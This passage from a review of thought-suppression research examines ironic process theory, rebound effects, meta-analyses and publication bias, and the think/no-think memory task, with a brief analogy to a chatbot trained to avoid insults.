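Every student in their experiment was trying to avoid thinking of the bear, so the result could reflect either weakened avoidance or an ironic increase.

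The psychologists Förster and Liberman developed the theory of motivational inference, which resembles the self-perception explanation that Wegner and colleagues considered in 1987. As evidence for the theory, *A motivational model of post-suppressional rebound* reports that rebound disappeared when people could attribute the difficulty of suppressing a thought to something external. It also reports that expressing the thought after suppression made it less accessible, as if this had satisfied a need.

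Neither result follows from ironic process theory. Blaming the difficulty on something else should not affect an unconscious search, and expressing a thought would normally prime it further. In *Suppressing Thoughts of Evaluation*, Slepian, Oikawa and Smyth (2014) extended the argument from rebound to effects during suppression, finding that suppressed thoughts did not become more accessible when people could blame intrusive thoughts on their surroundings.

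However, people cannot infer a desire from failure until they have failed, so this inference cannot explain the first failure. Förster and Liberman have also suggested that the instruction itself might lead people to expect difficulty, since an experimenter would have little reason to forbid thoughts of white bears unless people were likely to have them. To check whether this could explain their own results, Wallaert and colleagues showed 78 students one of the two instructions and asked how motivated the experimenter expected people to be to think of a bear. The ratings were somewhat higher for the instruction with permission (7.03 against 6.23), but the difference was not significant. If such expectations had caused the failures, students given permission should have failed at least as often as the others.

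According to the goal interruption theory, unfinished goals stay on people's minds. Suppression has no natural end, so the goal and the forbidden thought both remain active. Wenzlaff and Wegner rejected this theory in 2000, arguing that it could not explain why thoughts return during suppression. Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024), in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, suggest that it can. A thought may have to intrude at first so that people can suppress it for longer afterwards, in which case a short experiment would measure intrusions when they are most frequent. In the 1987 experiment, participants rang the bell less often as each five-minute period went on, which fits this suggestion, though boredom would have the same effect.

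Niczyporuk thinks no single theory explains all the data, largely because the results of white-bear experiments are so inconsistent. The theories are also compatible, since a person might dislike being told what to think and also monitor for the forbidden thought.

### Load or task switching?

Mamat and colleagues also argue that the experiments may not measure what Wegner thought they measured. One problem is that people can follow the instruction to "try not to think" of something in several ways. They might block out all thoughts for a moment, think of a pink elephant, repeat a tune in their heads or daydream about dinner. The 1987 experimenters did not check whether students were continuously trying to suppress the thought. Ironic process theory describes suppression as a search for distracters, so it may not apply in the same way to someone who blocks a thought without replacing it.

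Mamat and colleagues' other objection is that the apparent effect of load could come from task switching. A person in a word-association experiment has to switch repeatedly between suppressing a target, listening to prompts and responding to them. This switching could bring back the suppressed word even if load has no special effect on an operating process. Switching can improve memory for irrelevant material and impair memory for relevant material. It may also interrupt strategies that depend on repetition, such as humming a tune. And when people turn to a new task, they inhibit the previous one and need time to resume it, so they may briefly do little to suppress the target. If this is right, load that involves no task switching should not make suppression backfire.

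In Wegner and Erber's first experiment, the hurried and unhurried participants trying to suppress a word had the same tasks to switch between and differed only in time pressure. The need to switch therefore cannot by itself explain why the hurried group said the forbidden word more often, though hurry could have made each switch more disruptive.

Like a failing brake, interrupting suppression can only return the target to its ordinary level. It therefore doesn't explain why people trying not to be sexist gave more sexist answers than people with no such aim. It also doesn't explain why concentrators in the 1993 experiment responded more slowly to unrelated words than to the target, because interruption should only have removed the difference in response times. Better memory for irrelevant material might explain the concentrators' result, since the unrelated words were irrelevant to what they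 were trying to think about. But it would explain the suppressors' result only if the forbidden word also counted as irrelevant, even though it was the subject of their instructions.

Mamat and colleagues raise a separate problem with the 1993 research on mood. Participants had just written about a happy or sad event, and remembering a number may have brought back other recent memories. The event would then have come to mind because it was recent, not because of monitoring. A defender could answer that participants with no mood instructions had also been reminiscing, so recent memories should have affected them too.

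A direct test needs mental load without a second task. One study that Wegner cites comes close. People who were urged to fall asleep as quickly as possible while Sousa marches played had particular trouble sleeping. Listening to a march requires no answers or memorising, so it involves little task switching. However, trying to fall asleep is different from trying to avoid a particular thought, so a similar experiment with white bears is needed to answer the objection properly.

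## How well have the findings held up?

Other laboratories began repeating the white-bear experiment within a few years of its publication, and they disagreed about the rebound from the start. Later meta-analyses mostly support Wegner's predictions, but the evidence for immediate enhancement comes from very few experiments, and that for rebound depends heavily on small studies.

### Early replications

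*An experimental investigation of thought suppression* (Clark, Ball and Pape, 1991) used a taped story instead of the bear. After playing the tape, the experimenters had people think aloud for two periods. In the first, they asked one group not to think about the tape. Two control groups could think about anything, and the experimenters told one of them that this included the tape. In the second, everyone could think about anything.

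In the first period, the suppressors had fewer thoughts about the tape than the control groups, so there was no immediate enhancement. In the second, they had more than people who had not suppressed, which is a rebound. Unlike in the 1987 experiments, the thoughts returned without anyone asking participants to have them. The same laboratory later found a rebound without immediate enhancement twice more.

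Merckelbach, Muris and colleagues (1991), in *Rebound Effects of Thought Suppression*, also used a white bear but relaxed the instructions for the final period, telling people that they could think of the bear but didn't have to. Earlier suppression did not make thoughts of the bear more frequent. In a second experiment, people who were better at suppressing thoughts of the bear had fewer of them afterwards. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Wegner and colleagues' suggestion that successful suppression prepares people to think of the bear later. However, the result may simply reflect that some people report more thoughts than others in both periods.

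Merckelbach and colleagues did find one immediate effect of suppression. Fluctuations in the skin's electrical conductance, which they regarded as related to thoughts, increased as soon as people began suppressing. These fluctuations also increase with arousal and effort, so the rise might only reflect the effort of suppressing.

Rutledge, Hollenberg and Hancock (1993), in *Individual Differences in the Wegner Rebound Effect*, found no rebound for thoughts of a white bear or of an upcoming test. They wondered whether their students differed from Wegner's. In a second experiment, they classified people as rebounders or non-rebounders by comparing how often each person expressed a thought before and after suppressing it. The rebounders scored higher on the mathematics section of a college entrance exam. Later research by the same group again linked rebound to higher exam scores, although most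 people did not rebound. Nobody had predicted this link, and ironic process theory does not obviously imply it.

The wording of the final instruction may explain some of these differences, but it cannot explain all of them. Clark and colleagues found a rebound when they left people free to think of anything, but Merckelbach and colleagues gave people similar freedom and found none. Perhaps a story that people have just heard comes back to mind more easily than an arbitrary animal.

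Reviewers disagreed about how consistent the evidence was. *Paradoxical and less paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (2000) called the laboratory findings on paradoxical effects "highly consistent", but *Suppression of obsession-like thoughts in nonclinical individuals* (2001) called the findings on thought frequency inconsistent.

### Three meta-analyses

Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) carried out the earliest of the three main meta-analyses, covering 28 studies. According to the textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation*, they found that target thoughts decreased during suppression and increased after it ended. The rebound was small to moderate, and its size depended on the target and how experimenters measured thoughts. It was no larger in people with clinical diagnoses, though only eight studies included such people.

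Clinicians were interested in suppression because it might help to cause obsessions. Trying to suppress an upsetting thought might make it more frequent, which would lead the person to suppress it harder. If difficulty with suppression sustains psychological disorders, unwanted thoughts should recur more often in people with those disorders. *Psychopathology and thought suppression* (Magee, Harden and Teachman, 2012) compared people with and without disorders or their symptoms and found no overall difference in recurrence. People with symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder even had relatively fewer recurrences during suppression than people without them, though the differences between groups were typically small. This counts against one clinical use of the theory but leaves open whether suppression backfires in people generally.

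Neither meta-analysis estimated immediate enhancement separately for experiments with cognitive load. Wang and colleagues therefore argued that the earlier meta-analyses had not tested Wegner's theory fairly, because it predicts immediate enhancement only under load. They searched for studies up to the end of 2018, including unpublished theses, and found 31 that met their criteria and reported enough data. These yielded 83 effects, 42 measured during suppression and 41 afterwards. In the table, a positive *d* means that suppressors had more target thoughts, or easier access to them, than people who had to concentrate on the target.

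| When measured | Load during suppression | Effects | People | Average *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression | No | 35 | 1,537 | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression | Yes | 7 | 355 | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| After suppression | No | 38 | 1,555 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| After suppression | Yes | 3 | 81 | 0.08 | −0.75 to 0.90 |

The results during suppression match the theory's predictions. Without load, suppressors had far fewer target thoughts than concentrators, but with load they had somewhat more. The two averages differ by 1.73, with an interval from 1.19 to 2.26, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

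Across all 41 effects, the average rebound was also 0.19 (0.02 to 0.35), which is small. At that size, a randomly chosen former suppressor would have more target thoughts than a randomly chosen former concentrator about 55% of the time. The data can't show whether load matters for rebound, because only three effects measured rebound under load and their interval is compatible with a large rebound or a large reduction. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that rebound occurs regardless of load, as they had predicted.

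Niczyporuk points out that all three meta-analyses found a rebound. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because they are not independent. Wang and colleagues searched the reference lists of the two earlier meta-analyses, and took some effect sizes from Abramowitz and colleagues when the original data were unavailable.

### Seven effects under load

The evidence for immediate enhancement comes from four papers. Two report the experiments by Wegner and Erber and by Slepian and colleagues. In the third, Cioffi and Holloway studied the suppression of pain. Wang and colleagues counted having to tolerate that pain as load. In the fourth, Magee and Zinbarg asked people with and without social anxiety to suppress a negative memory. An indirect measure, such as how quickly people name the colour of a word, does not ask them about their thoughts.

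| Experiment | Load | People | Measure | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wegner and Erber, word association | Time pressure | 56 | Indirect | 0.54 |
| Wegner and Erber, colour naming | Remembering a number | 23 | Indirect | 0.76 |
| Cioffi and Holloway | Tolerating pain | 42 | Indirect | 0.81 |
| Slepian and colleagues, first sample | Remembering a number | 96 | Indirect | 0.45 |
| Slepian and colleagues, second sample | Remembering a number | 99 | Indirect | 0.20 |
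| Magee and Zinbarg, anxious sample | Remembering a number | 19 | Self-report | −0.28 |
| Magee and Zinbarg, non-anxious sample | Remembering a number | 20 | Self-report | −0.65 |

Slepian and colleagues contributed more than half of the participants. All five effects from indirect measures are positive, while both effects from self-reports are negative. Wang and colleagues noticed this pattern and suggested that the type of measure might matter as well as cognitive load.

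The problem is more serious than that suggestion implies, because load and type of measure almost always go together in their data. Of the 42 effects during suppression, 35 were measured without load, and 34 of those come from self-reports. All six effects from indirect measures are positive, including the only one without load, while 32 of the 36 from self-reports are negative, including both of those with load. The type of measure therefore predicts the direction of an effect at least as well as load does. The difference between −1.38 and 0.34 might largely reflect the difference between counting people's reports and testing how easily a word comes to mind.

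The best answer to this objection comes from experiments that vary load while keeping the measure the same. Wegner and Erber did this by varying the time pressure in their word-association task, and their results suggest that load probably has an effect. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most experiments with load had no condition without it, so their analysis compares different sets of studies and does not test the effect of adding load within an experiment.

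Wang and colleagues could not obtain enough data to include Wegner's 1993 research on mood or the unpublished experiment in which people tried to avoid sexist remarks while rushed. Both had supported the theory, so including them might have raised the average. Seven effects are also too few to show whether other laboratories ran similar experiments, found no effect and never published them.

### Compared with whom?

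All of these averages use a concentration control. The choice of control affects the size of an effect and can reverse its direction. Suppose three groups do the same task under the same load. One group suppresses thoughts of a target, one concentrates on the target, and one is free to think of anything. The table gives invented counts of target thoughts for two such experiments.

| | Free to think of anything | Concentrating | Suppressing |
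|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment A | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Experiment B | 10 | 11 | 13 |

In both experiments, suppressors have two more target thoughts than concentrators, so a meta-analysis with a concentration control could record the same immediate enhancement for each. In A, however, suppression still helps a little, because suppressors have 9 target thoughts and people who are free to think of anything have 10. The enhancement appears only because load disrupts the concentrators' focus so badly that they think of the target less than the free-thought group does. In B, suppressors think of the target more than they would have without trying to avoid it. Without the free-thought group, nobody could distinguish the weakened avoidance in A from the ironic increase in B.

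This possibility is plausible because ironic process theory predicts that load will harm concentration. The average of 0.34 combines any such decline among concentrators with any increase among suppressors.

They excluded free-thought comparisons because people who may think of anything have no goal to fail at. Suppressing and concentrating both take effort and have a goal, so either can fail and produce the opposite of what the person wanted. Comparing the two is a reasonable way to test whether load reverses the results of people's intentions. But someone deciding whether to suppress a worry usually wants to know how suppressing it compares with leaving it alone, rather than with concentrating on it.

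Without load, by contrast, a concentration control can make suppression look more successful than it is. *Summoning white bears or letting them free* (Rassin, Muris and colleagues, 2005) compared two instructions that experimenters use for control periods. Telling people to think about white bears increased thoughts of bears, whereas telling them to think of anything, including white bears, did not. The study contributes an effect of −1.48 to Wang and colleagues' data, and some of that effect must come from participants in the concentration group thinking about bears as instructed.

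Comparing suppressors with people told to concentrate on the target could hide an ironic increase even without load. In the first 1987 experiment, students who began by suppressing the bear thought of it about six times. If students free to think of anything would have thought of it only three times, suppression would have doubled the number. Clark and colleagues offer some reassurance, since their suppressors thought about the taped story less than people free to think of anything. But those people had just heard the story, so they had good reason to think about it. An arbitrary target such as a white bear might hardly occur to people who aren't trying to suppress it, particularly if nobody has mentioned it.

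### Small studies and the rebound

Small studies can make a meta-analysis misleading if journals prefer significant results. Suppose there is no rebound. With 20 people per group, chance will occasionally produce a statistically significant rebound, but only if the observed *d* is about 0.64 or more. With 200 people per group, about 0.2 is enough. The small studies that get published will therefore exaggerate the effect more than the large ones.

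Researchers look for this pattern by plotting each study's effect against its standard error, a measure of imprecision that is larger in small studies. They then fit a line such as

*d* = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> × SE.

If imprecise studies report larger effects, *b*<sub>1</sub> is positive. *b*<sub>0</sub> is the effect that the line predicts for a perfectly precise study, with a standard error of zero. Wang and colleagues used a variant of this method that replaces the standard error with its square. Their corrected estimate of rebound was −0.07, which was not significantly different from zero. The correction did not change the direction or significance of their results during suppression.

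The individual results show why the correction makes such a difference. The four largest samples tested for rebound had between 87 and 144 people, and their effects were −0.12, −0.13, −0.19 and −0.12, all slightly in the opposite direction to rebound. Niczyporuk notes that 19 of the 41 effects (46%) are negative, compared with 18% in the meta-analysis by Abramowitz and colleagues, and suggests that rebound may be an artefact of publication bias.

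Another possible explanation is that the large studies found less rebound because of their design, not their size. Three of those four samples come from Rutledge and colleagues, who had everyone express the thought, then suppress it, then express it again. They measured rebound as the increase from the first period to the last. People may have run out of things to say by the last period, which would hide a rebound. Weighted by sample size, the average effect is about −0.11 for experiments of this kind and about 0.28 for the others.

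Unpublished research offers a more direct check on publication bias. Wang and colleagues included eight rebound effects from six unpublished theses. Weighted by sample size, these average about −0.05, compared with about 0.21 for the published effects. Publication bias would produce such a gap, but eight small samples can easily differ from the rest by chance, and several of them involved people with symptoms of a disorder.

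Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that there is no rebound. The correction becomes unreliable when studies differ a lot, and they attribute 72% of the variation among rebound effects to real differences between studies. Rebound might therefore happen in some circumstances and not in others, which an average near zero would hide.

Decisions about what to include also affect an average this close to zero. Merckelbach and colleagues found no rebound in thoughts of white bears, but Wang and colleagues list that experiment with a rebound of 0.75 on an indirect measure, apparently the skin readings. This seems to contradict their rule of preferring people's reports to indirect measures when both were available. The relaxed instructions also don't fit their requirement for a control group that deliberately concentrates on the target. But they also list the first 1987 experiment without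 the second, which found a larger rebound. They had to leave out eight eligible papers and theses for lack of data, including one by Förster and Liberman, who had found a rebound, and Gildston's 1998 thesis, *Nonreplicating white bears and other irrepressible cautions*, which presumably found none.

### What counts as a thought?

Self-reports and indirect measures have different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues suggest that people's reluctance to admit failure might conceal immediate enhancement in self-reports. In experiments without cognitive load, this reluctance would also make suppression look more effective than it is.

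It is also often unclear what people should report. Niczyporuk asks whether a thought about a bear's teeth counts, or a brief memory of the instruction not to think of bears. Two people with the same thoughts might therefore ring the bell a different number of times. If suppression makes people more alert to borderline cases, it could also change what they count as a thought of the bear, and that change could last into the period when experimenters test for rebound.

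Indirect measures avoid these problems but mostly capture accessibility, so the two kinds of measure can disagree for more than one reason. Magee and Zinbarg's negative results could mean that participants hid their thoughts, or equally that load makes a suppressed thought more accessible without making people think it more often. Testing the same people with both kinds of measure would help, preferably in a sample large enough to detect a modest effect.

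Christine Purdon raises similar objections in her encyclopedia article *Thought Suppression* (2020). She writes that people accept the ironic increase "as psychological fact", although the results are highly inconsistent and depend heavily on artefacts of the experiments. She also questions whether experimenters pay enough attention to a person's history with a thought and their reasons for suppressing it. A student who has never worried about white bears differs in both respects from someone who has spent years trying to avoid an upsetting memory. Purdon suggests that it may be better to study the effects of failed suppression, for example whether people recall the target more easily or pay more attention to related things.

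Her complaint about overconfidence still applies. *No sound is more distracting than the one you're trying not to hear*, published in 2022, says that ample research has established paradoxical effects of suppression in the long term, under the right circumstances. By then, Wang and colleagues had reported that the rebound was indistinguishable from zero after correction. "Long term" also overstates the evidence, since experimenters have generally measured rebound over a period no longer than the suppression itself. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether rebound persists beyond the first ten minutes.

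Very few experiments have studied longer suppression. In one by Trinder and Salkovskis, people suppressed a personal intrusive thought for four days in their everyday lives. They reported more intrusions than people who had to concentrate on theirs (*d* = 1.67), though the experiment had only 32 participants. This is the largest positive effect during suppression in the data of Wang and colleagues, who classify the experiment as having no load. The theory's supporters could argue that the distraction and stress of daily life imposed a load anyway.

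### The missing large replication

A large preregistered experiment could resolve much of this uncertainty. Researchers would publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, making it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. If several laboratories followed the same plan, the result would also depend less on any one group of students. Wang and colleagues called for studies of this kind in 2020, both for rebound and for immediate enhancement under load. As of late 2026, no preregistered or multi-laboratory replication of the white-bear procedure appears to have been published. Niczyporuk's December 2025 review mentions an ongoing replication at several sites, but of a different procedure, in which people practise stopping particular memories.

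The closest recent attempt is a University of Groningen bachelor's thesis, *The relationship between reported individual differences in thought suppression and rebound effect* (Scheibner, 2025), which describes a replication of the music experiment by Wenzlaff and colleagues. Six students tested 61 others, replacing the white bear with a white whale so that psychology students would not recognise the experiment, and found no rebound. However, the group told to suppress thoughts of the whale did not report significantly fewer of them in the first period than the group told to express them, and the sombre music had no significant effect on mood. The experiment therefore never established the conditions that were supposed to cause a rebound, so its result is weak evidence about whether one exists.

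The students had calculated that they needed 119 people, assuming an effect equivalent to a *d* of 0.6. If the true rebound is 0.19, an experiment would need about 435 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The rebound effects in the meta-analysis come from samples of about 40 people on average, and an experiment with two groups of 20 would have less than a one in ten chance of detecting a rebound that small. Most failures to find a rebound are therefore weak evidence against a small one. If the true effect is small, most experiments that did find a rebound must have overestimated it.

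### A verdict on each effect

The most secure finding is that suppression usually reduces target thoughts while it lasts, provided people have mental capacity to spare. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, this held even in comparison with people who were free to think about anything. The average benefit is very large partly because some control groups were deliberately thinking of the target.

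Immediate enhancement under load is plausible but not well established. Wegner predicted it, and it appeared in an experiment that varied time pressure. There is reasonably good evidence that load can make a suppressed word easier to bring to mind than a word people are concentrating on. The evidence that people consciously think of the target more often is much weaker, and the meta-analysis can't show that they would have been better off not suppressing it. An experiment could test this by giving people a target to suppress, a target to concentrate on or no target, each with and without load, and measuring how easily the target comes to mind as well as how often people report thinking of it.

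Rebound has not been shown to be a general effect. Clark and colleagues found it in the more natural case where people were free to think of anything, and the experiments with slides and music suggest that it may depend on reminders from the period of suppression. But the average rebound is probably small, if there is one, and the evidence is also compatible with none. It is not known whether cognitive load during suppression makes a later rebound larger.

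## Does practised suppression also backfire?

The students in the white-bear experiments suppressed one thought for about five minutes because an experimenter asked them to. A chatbot learns to avoid insults over very many training examples, and then avoids them without being told to. People who have practised avoiding something, or who avoid it out of habit, are therefore more like the chatbot than those students are. Practice might make them better at suppression than beginners, or it might make them worse if each attempt leaves the thing they are avoiding a little more active in their minds.

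Most of the evidence on practice comes from the think/no-think task, in which people repeatedly stop themselves from recalling particular memories. On average, they later remember those memories slightly worse than ones they left alone, which is the opposite of a rebound. Some careful replications have found little or no forgetting, but they haven't found a rebound either.

### Learning not to recall a word

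Anderson and Green (2001), in *Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control*, introduced the task. Their first experiment had 32 students and three stages.

1. The students learned 40 pairs of words, such as "ordeal" and "roach". The experimenters tested and corrected them until they could recall at least half of the second words on seeing the first.
2. The first words then appeared on a screen one at a time, as cues. For some cues, the students had to say the second word aloud. For others, they had to keep looking at the cue for four seconds without letting the second word come to mind at all. If they said it, they heard a loud beep. Each pair came up 1, 8 or 16 times, except for some baseline pairs that did not come up in this stage.
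3. Finally, the experimenters told the students that the ban no longer applied and asked for the second word of every pair.

The students recalled the suppressed words worse than the baseline words, and recall fell steadily as the number of suppressions rose. Psychologists call this suppression-induced forgetting. If suppression kept a memory active, the students should have recalled the suppressed words better. The baseline words are a control, like the untrained copy of the chatbot, because they show how well people would have remembered a word if they had never tried to avoid it.

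The students might have remembered the words but withheld them, perhaps because they guessed what the experimenters wanted. In a second experiment, Anderson and Green encouraged guessing and paid for correct answers, but the forgetting remained. In a third, they told students that trying not to think about something makes people think about it more, so they could expect to remember the suppressed words especially well. Most students believed this, but they still remembered those words worse.

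Suppression could cause forgetting in several ways. The students might have thought of something else whenever they saw "ordeal", and this new association might have interfered with recall later. The link between "ordeal" and "roach" might have weakened. Or the memory of "roach" itself might have become harder to reach. To separate these explanations, Anderson and Green also tested the students with new cues, such as "insect r___". The students again recalled suppressed words less well than baseline words. A weaker link to "ordeal" can't explain that, so Anderson and Green concluded that people inhibit the memory itself.

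In the second stage of a fourth experiment, the cues that had called for suppression instead required 16 students to recall the second word without saying it aloud. This produced no reliable forgetting, even after 16 repetitions. Staying silent about a memory therefore seems to have a different effect from keeping it out of mind. The distinction also matters for the polite chatbot, because developers can see that it doesn't write insults but may not know what has changed inside it.

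The sixteen four-second suppressions in these experiments add up to about a minute of practice, which is less time than a student in the 1987 experiments spent suppressing thoughts of the bear. But the task adds repetition, because people see the same reminder many times and have to stop the same response each time.

### A small and unreliable effect

Other laboratories soon had trouble repeating the result. Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues report three unsuccessful attempts in *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*. Many later experiments did find forgetting, and the meta-analysis *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* puts the average effect at a *d* of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. On tests with the original cue, people recalled about 6% fewer suppressed words than baseline words. At least on those tests, people forgot more when they had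 suppressed a memory more often. Forgetting was also greater for personal memories and worries than for words or pictures. Results varied so much between studies that a new experiment could easily find much more or less forgetting than the average.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders* (2020), found a similar average of 0.28 in healthy people but warned that publication bias might have inflated it. Preregistered experiments are less vulnerable to this bias, and two recent ones provide little support for the effect.

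The first, *Suppression-induced forgetting a pre-registered replication of the think/no-think paradigm* (2023), tested 150 people over the internet, with an experimenter supervising. Estimated forgetting was only 0.03 with the original cues (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.20) and 0.06 with new cues. For the original cues, a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no effect by a factor of nearly eight. The online setting might have weakened the effect, though other researchers have found the effect online.

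Wolsink, Jacob and Merz (2026), in *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up*, had 80 people in a laboratory suppress each of a set of words ten times. People recalled 87% of the suppressed words and 89% of the baseline words. The difference was just significant (p = .040), but the Bayesian analysis slightly favoured no effect. The experimenters also expected successful recall to be slower for suppressed words, but found no reliable delay. More than half of the participants said afterwards that they had expected a memory test, so some may have kept checking that they still knew the words. However, an earlier study found that expecting a test made no difference to forgetting.

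These replications are evidence against backfiring as well as against forgetting. A rebound would appear as better recall of suppressed words than of baseline words. The interval from the online experiment allows for only a very small improvement. In the laboratory experiment, average recall was slightly lower for suppressed words than for baseline words, even though it had room to improve, since recall of words that people had practised recalling reached 96%.

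*Controlling unwanted memories* (2021) describes a larger test, a replication at several sites with a plan reviewed in advance. It uses two common instructions: to think of something else on seeing a cue, and to avoid the thought without replacing it. Kevin van Schie of Tilburg University was due to present the project in Barcelona on 29 May 2026, in the APS symposium *Forgetting By Design* (2026). The summary of the whole symposium describes memory suppression as observable but sensitive to context, and gives no figures. No full report of the replication appears to have been published by early December 2026.

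There is also some doubt about whether suppression causes the forgetting. In the standard task, people practise recalling some words while they suppress others, and the practised words might interfere with the rest. *Intentional forgetting needs intentional remembering* compared 39 people who did the standard task with 40 who only suppressed words. Only the first group showed forgetting. These groups are too small to settle the question, but if the finding is right, practising a wanted response causes some of the forgetting that researchers have attributed to stopping an unwanted one. Niczyporuk also notes that forgetting is less robust when people are tested with new cues, and those tests provide the main behavioural evidence that people inhibit the memory itself.

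People with more anxiety may be an exception. In the 2020 meta-analysis, their average effect was −0.21 (interval −0.41 to −0.02), meaning that they showed an ironic increase, remembering suppressed material slightly better than baseline material. The interval only just excludes zero, but the finding makes it risky to generalise from healthy students to the people who most want to be rid of a thought.

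### Three days of suppressing fears

*Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (Mamat and Anderson, 2023) used more practice and more personal material. The experimenters recruited 120 adults from 16 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic and worked with them by video call. Each person listed fears, hopes and routine, neutral events that might occur in the next two years, and gave a cue word and one central detail for each. The experimenters then randomly assigned 61 people to suppress fears and 59 to suppress neutral events.

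The cue for an event appeared in red for four seconds. People had to recognise the event, then stop any further thought or image of it while still looking at the cue. They did this 36 times for each of eight events over three days. Eight similar events, whose cues did not appear during training, served as a baseline.

Straight after the training, people recalled the central detail less often for suppressed events than for baseline events. Suppressed events had also lost more vividness and provoked less anxiety. These averages could have hidden a few people for whom suppression backfired, so Mamat and Anderson counted everyone whose ratings had gone up.

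| People reporting an increase since before training | Suppressed events | Baseline events |
|---|---|---|
| Vividness of fears, straight after training (61 people) | 6 | 5 |
| Anxiety about fears, straight after training (61) | 15 | 15 |
| Vividness of neutral events, straight after training (59) | 15 | 14 |
| Vividness of fears, three months later (61) | 14 | 21 |
| Vividness of neutral events, three months later (59) | 15 | 13 |

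Fifteen people became more anxious about the fears they had practised suppressing, but this is not good evidence of a rebound, because just as many became more anxious about fears they had not practised suppressing (the baseline column).

The forgetting had gone after three months, when people recalled suppressed events as well as baseline events and found them about as vivid. This is weakened avoidance, since the suppressed events returned to the baseline level but did not rise above it. However, about four fifths of the people trained to suppress fears said they still used suppression in daily life, on new fears as well as trained ones. If they also used it on the baseline fears, that could have hidden a lasting difference in either direction.

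Mental health improved more in people who had suppressed fears than in those who had suppressed neutral events, according to a combined measure of depression, anxiety, worry, mood and well-being. The evidence for this difference was modest (p = .045). Three months later the groups no longer differed overall, though people who had suppressed fears were still less depressed than before the training. In this group, but not the other, those who had started with more anxiety had improved the most.

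This seems to conflict with the 2020 meta-analysis, in which anxious people failed to forget what they suppressed. Mamat and Anderson suggest that many such people can suppress thoughts but don't know it, or believe it is dangerous. Three days of practice may have changed their minds. About three quarters of the people who suppressed fears said they were surprised by how well they could do it. Alternatively, the training may have helped mainly by giving people confidence, not by making them forget.

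Both groups in the experiment practised suppression, so it can't show how either would have fared without training. It measured mental health only with questionnaires. Dolan (2024), in *Rethinking thought suppression*, adds that the fears concerned hypothetical events, which may differ from the memories that trouble patients. Only 11 people in the group that suppressed fears had symptoms suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder. Niczyporuk knows of no other experiment on how suppressing personally important thoughts affects mental health.

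Mamat and Anderson tested whether people could recall an event and how vivid it seemed when they did. They did not count how often each fear came to mind uninvited, which is the most important limit on the comparison with the white-bear studies. A fear could lose detail and still intrude more often, though one might then expect people to report more worry, and both groups reported less after the training.

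### Prejudice and other habits

Even three days of practice is short compared with a lifelong habit. Research on stereotypes comes closer to testing such a habit, because many people have tried for years to avoid judging others by the group they belong to.

This research began with a rebound that Macrae and colleagues reported in 1994. In their experiment, people saw a photograph of a skinhead and wrote about a typical day in his life. Those told to avoid stereotypes wrote less stereotyped descriptions. When they then described a second skinhead without that instruction, their descriptions were more stereotyped than those of people who had not been given it the first time. In another experiment, people who had suppressed the stereotype chose to sit further from a chair on which a skinhead had apparently left his belongings.

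The comparison group in these experiments was free to use stereotypes or not, so the result is an ironic increase, and it is more convincing than a comparison with a control group told to concentrate on the thought. But the samples were small, and participants again made only a single attempt at suppression, on an experimenter's instructions.

In 1998, Monteith and colleagues tested whether suppressing stereotypes of gay men also causes rebound in people who disapprove of those stereotypes. They found signs of rebound in more prejudiced people, but none in people with little prejudice against gay men. They suggested that people with egalitarian beliefs may have had more practice at avoiding stereotypes, and may have other ideas ready to put in their place.

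Practice is only one possible reason for the difference. People with little prejudice may have been less inclined to think in stereotypes to begin with, leaving less to rebound. They presumably wanted to avoid the stereotype anyway, so the instruction would have provoked less reactance. Researchers can't randomly assign people lifelong egalitarian habits, and the experiments don't separate these explanations.

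A lack of rebound also does not guarantee good behaviour under mental load. In an experiment by Wegner, Erber and Bowman, people completing sentences under time pressure gave more sexist answers when they were trying not to, whatever their attitudes. This effect, called immediate enhancement, might occur in people with egalitarian habits even if they never show a rebound.

Researchers also study habitual suppression with questionnaires, most often the White Bear Suppression Inventory. People who score highly on it tend to have more depression, anxiety, obsessions and other problems, but this doesn't establish that the habit is harmful. Niczyporuk explains that only some of the questions are about trying to avoid thoughts. Others are about having unwanted thoughts, and when researchers analyse the two kinds separately, mainly the answers about having unwanted thoughts are associated with psychological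 problems. People with more unwanted thoughts also have more to suppress, so the direction of cause is unclear.

Some evidence suggests that people who habitually suppress thoughts become good at it. The 2020 meta-analysis found the most forgetting, an average of 0.42, in people with a repressive coping style, who tend to avoid threatening thoughts and feelings. Niczyporuk describes a study by Hulbert and Anderson in which healthy people who had been through more trauma forgot more of what they suppressed, perhaps because they had more practice. But people who were already good at suppression may be more likely to make a habit of it and to stay healthy after a trauma. Niczyporuk concludes that existing methods reveal little about the effects of long-term, habitual suppression.

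### Stopping a memory and watching for a thought

Both traditions use the word "suppression", but they give people quite different things to do.

| | White bear | Think/no-think |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One thought, which the instructions name | Several memories, which the instructions for suppression don't name |
| Length of each attempt | Several minutes | A few seconds |
| Reminder | Whatever the person happens to notice or think of | A cue that the experimenter shows |
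| Usual measure afterwards | How often the thought occurs | Whether the person can recall the memory |

A student trying not to think of a white bear has to remember what to avoid throughout the task. Anderson and Huddleston regard this as the main flaw in the white-bear task, since the goal itself contains the forbidden thought. In the think/no-think task, people only need to know that "ordeal" is a cue for stopping. When the cue appears, they interrupt recall before the memory comes to mind, or push the memory out if it does. Brain imaging studies that Niczyporuk reviews suggest how this works. Control regions at the front of the brain become active, and activity falls in the hippocampus, which is needed for recalling memories.

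On this account, ironic process theory could be right about suppressing thoughts of a white bear without applying to the suppression of "roach". In the theory, a monitoring process searches for the unwanted thought and so makes it more accessible. Mamat and Anderson argue that a person who waits for a cue has less need to search, and that stopping a thought at a reminder is closer to how people suppress thoughts in everyday life.

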